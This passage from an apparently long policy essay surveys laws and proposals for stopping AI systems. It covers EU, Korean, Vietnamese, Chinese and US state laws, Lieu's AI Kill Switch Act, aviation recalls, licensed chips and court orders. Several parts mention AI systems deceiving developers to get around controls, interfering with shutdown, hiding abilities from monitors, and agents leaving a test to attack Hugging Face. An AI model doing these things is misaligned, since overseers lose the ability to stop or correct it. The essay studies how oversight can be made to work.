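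For a general chatbot, Article 93 matters more because it is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to the general-purpose model underneath other products. Under the Act, the Commission's demand is a "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluations under Article 92 can supply the evidence for the request. The power is also blunt, because withdrawing a model stops every product built on it, including those, such as a school's reading tutor, that nobody has complained about.

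### Korea, Vietnam and China

A 2020 Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI services. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate it if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. This trigger is clear and doesn't depend on the company's opinion of its product. But the science ministry can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. An agency could tell a company to activate a function it never built, and the company would presumably have good cause to refuse. Because so many agencies can give the instruction, each may also wait for another to do it.

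Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Emergency shutdown appears once in the law, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must report the incident and help with the repair. The authority can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act.

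Systems that were already running when the Vietnamese law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can suspend any of these systems that poses a risk of serious harm, even if no harm has occurred yet. As written, the law makes it easier to act early against an old system than a new one.

China's rules mostly control content. Under 2023 rules, a provider of generative AI must stop producing illegal content when it finds any, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Rules for human-like chatbots, which took effect on July 15, 2026, require providers to limit or stop their service if they discover a major security threat.

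The chatbot rules also require a provider to have an emergency plan, set security requirements in advance for ending the service, and warn users before it ends. The warning matters to people who have grown attached to a companion chatbot. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000, so a suspension is a much bigger threat to a large company.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

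In California, the developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours to notify an office in the Department of Financial Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws give the developer 24 hours to notify an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police.

Neither law gives anyone the power to stop the model or specifies how the recipient of a report should respond. A police officer who hears that a model has escaped its developer's control may not know whom to call. A court could intervene if somebody sued, but both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so a person with a good claim may never learn of the incident. California's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, as he did over the Hugging Face attack.

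SB 53 gives courts another possible source of evidence in a developer's safety staff. It forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no equivalent AI-specific protection.

The thirteen chatbot laws passed by twelve states require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. None requires the chatbot to end a conversation. California's PAUSE Act, which didn't pass, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible sign of a crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it. The moderator would have worked for the company. The pause might also have left a desperate person with nobody to talk to, so it would have helped only if the moderator was quick.

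An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Even if he had signed it, the shutdown requirement wouldn't have covered copies that other people had downloaded.

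### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give a public authority power over a running system, which no American AI law now does. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that make the companies it covers able to do four things:

1. stop a model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
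3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the system down.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident could be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a loss of control. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage would also count.

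A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other technical review. This is better than the sworn statements in the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases, which nobody had to check. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take a company to court.

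The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, the bill would not cover new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from the model in 2025. On that reading, the company would have been outside the bill during the dispute that showed the need for a clear procedure. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill lets her redefine which companies and systems it covers.

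Similarly, the bill may not cover the incident that Lieu cites in support of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's agents did leave the test, so a lawyer could argue that the attack happened outside it, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem.

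Another clause could weaken the duty to keep a shutdown mechanism working. A violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose mechanism failed in an emergency could repair it three weeks later and argue that it never broke the law.

The bill also doesn't say when a system may return to service. An order would have no expiry date, and the company wouldn't know what it had to prove to get the order lifted.

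In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will have more influence over the agenda next year.

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state reporting laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. One of its sponsors published a summary in November under which stricter state laws would survive, but according to Broadband Breakfast, new bill text hasn't followed.

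### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation regulators have long experience with the step that AI laws leave out. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, shortly after China and Europe did. The problem had several causes. Flight-control software could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, pilots hadn't learned how to respond, and the regulator had certified the design anyway.

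Returning the planes to service took more than a software patch. Boeing rewrote the software, airlines retrained their pilots, and the regulator reviewed and recertified the aircraft. On November 18, 2020, after 20 months, the regulator lifted the ban and issued a directive listing the corrections each plane needed before it could fly. The grounding order had set no return date. The planes could return once there was proof that the danger was gone, even if accident investigators hadn't finished their work.

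The 737 MAX was checked before it returned to service, but in the 2023 Tesla recall the cars stayed on the road while the company updated their software. In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, the US car-safety regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update, which drivers were already relying on, was adequate.

A judge has the same choice with a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. She can stop those answers until an expert has tested the repair, or let them continue while the company installs a filter and have the expert test it afterwards. Letting them continue is easier to justify when a failure would be minor or users would suffer badly without the service. Waiting for proof is less disruptive for one function of a chatbot than for an airliner, because the company can keep everything else running.

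The return of Fable 5 resembled that of the 737 MAX, with a repair, a government check and a staged return, but no law required these steps for Fable 5. Next time, the company and the government might disagree about what counts as a repair, and no AI law specifies who would decide.

### Keeping an off switch ready

Perez proposes that every firm controlling one of the six places where someone can interrupt an agent should have to maintain the ability to interrupt it there. Before a system goes into use, the firms would also have to agree on a plan for stopping it that binds all of them. For a pharmacy's chatbot, the plan might list who answers the phone at night at the pharmacy, the model provider and the cloud company, who acts first, and how each confirms that its part has stopped.

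Voluntary cooperation has worked before, but it is fragile. When the Conficker computer worm began to spread worldwide in late 2008, antivirus firms, internet providers and the organizations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

People also have to know the switch exists and that they may use it. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a Boston-area subway station, trapping him. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. An AI company's night staff would probably need drills for the same reason.

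The main objection is the cost to small developers. A startup with six employees can't keep an engineer on call all night and hire lawyers to negotiate a shutdown plan with a cloud company. Lieu's bill addresses this with high thresholds and exemptions for personal, academic and non-commercial use. But size is an imperfect guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it targeted only the largest models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

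The duty could instead depend on what the system does. A startup whose agent only sorts photographs may need only a written note of how to cancel its keys. If its agent can move money or control machinery, it is reasonable to expect the startup to pay for a tested shutdown. Being able to stop the whole system is usually cheap, while being able to stop one function or one group of users is expensive, so a law could require small firms to have only a full shutdown.

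### Emergency orders to cloud companies

A second proposal from Perez would help when the operator of a dangerous agent refuses to stop it or cannot be found. If necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm, an agency could order a specified activity to be interrupted by cloud companies, sites that host models, or services that carry an agent's requests. The order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for resuming the activity, limit the disruption to other customers, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. The companies affected could get a prompt review.

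Critics fear that a government would use such powers against companies it dislikes. Charles (2026) makes this charge against Lieu's bill in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warning in the headline that it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the fear plausible. An administration could be tempted to find an "incident" at a company whose chatbot criticizes it.

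Supporters can answer that the government already stops AI systems under laws with fewer safeguards, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A dedicated law could provide such a process.

Lieu's bill provides only part of what is needed. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision. A popular chatbot could therefore be offline for weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

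Older laws involve a judge earlier. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order if going to court first is impracticable, but the order lasts 60 days at most. An AI law could combine these approaches by letting an agency halt a system for a few days, then requiring it to persuade a judge that the halt is justified. That would limit political abuse without requiring a hearing before anyone could stop an AI agent attacking a hospital, but it would give the judge very little time to understand the system.

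A sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on the system, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. If a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients to see first, stopping it mid-shift could do more harm than the fault the order was meant to correct. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version, though an earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault.

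Perez also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI system. The service could be slower than normal, but a hospital would need enough trained staff to sort patients by hand. This costs money every year for an emergency that may never come, and staff lose skills they don't practice. But hospitals already plan for power cuts, and the same preparation would help if a model failed without any order from a court or agency.

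### Chips that need renewed permission

Chips that need regular renewal of their authorization would stop working without it, whereas a system with an ordinary off switch runs until somebody stops it. A security module in each chip would check for a digital license that expires after a set time, and the manufacturer or a regulator would decide whether to renew it. They could stop the system by refusing renewal, without having to find the machine or get its owner to cooperate.

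With a 30-day license, a chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour license would cut that to an hour, but if the renewal service broke down for two hours, every chip that relied on it would stop.

Such a system would also attract attackers, who could shut down data centers by blocking the renewals, or steal the signing key and issue licenses to chips that a regulator wanted to stop. Attackers have targeted industrial shutdown systems before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally halted the plant.

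Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the signing key offline, requiring several people to approve each refusal, and staggering the expiry dates. Ordinary off switches need protection too. Perez wants firms to use a system that the agent can't alter to verify who is giving a stop command and whether that person is entitled to give it. These precautions slow a stop, which matters if an agent is already doing damage.

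Renewable licenses would be of little use for most court orders. A chip can't detect whether it is calculating a dangerous dose or a train timetable, and chips already in data centers lack the required module. The licenses would suit a government that wants to stop a whole data center much better than a judge who wants to protect one group of users.

### Evidence from outside the company

The firms that use a model often notice its failures before its developer does. For example, a bank sees which customers a system turns away, and a hospital sees which patients come back. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez would have it tell them all at the same time. He would also give deployers access to the provider's test records, and require the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a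 deadline if a deployer presents credible evidence of danger. He would attach confidentiality rules because providers may object that rivals could learn their secrets from the test records.

Connecticut is trying something narrower. From 2027 to 2030, the state may approve up to five independent organizations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk, if the companies choose to take part. The results can be used as evidence only in certain private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, not in cases the state brings. A company will presumably show the judge a good result, and it can avoid the test if it expects a bad one, so a judge shouldn't read much into a certificate until she knows which version of the model the organization examined.

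### Preparations a judge can order

A court doesn't have to wait for legislators to do all of this. The music publishers suing Anthropic waited 16 months for a ruling on their request for an injunction, which is long enough to plan how a company would carry one out. Early in a case, a judge could tell the company to file a confidential plan that lists the controls it has, how long each takes to work, and who would lose the service. The judge could also appoint an expert to watch the company try out the most important control on a test system.

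The company can fairly object that it hasn't lost yet and shouldn't have to build expensive tools for an order that may never come. A judge could therefore ask only for the plan at first, and consider ordering new tools once the claimant has shown a good chance of winning.

A judge can also set the conditions for lifting a restriction in advance. Otherwise, when circumstances change and the defendant asks the court to lift the injunction, the two sides may spend months arguing over what the defendant has to prove. Suppose a judge stops a pharmacy's chatbot from answering dosing questions because it can't recognize children. Her order could let the chatbot answer adults again once an independent tester finds that a new age check catches an agreed share of minors. The pharmacy and the parents who sued would then both know what the age check has to achieve.
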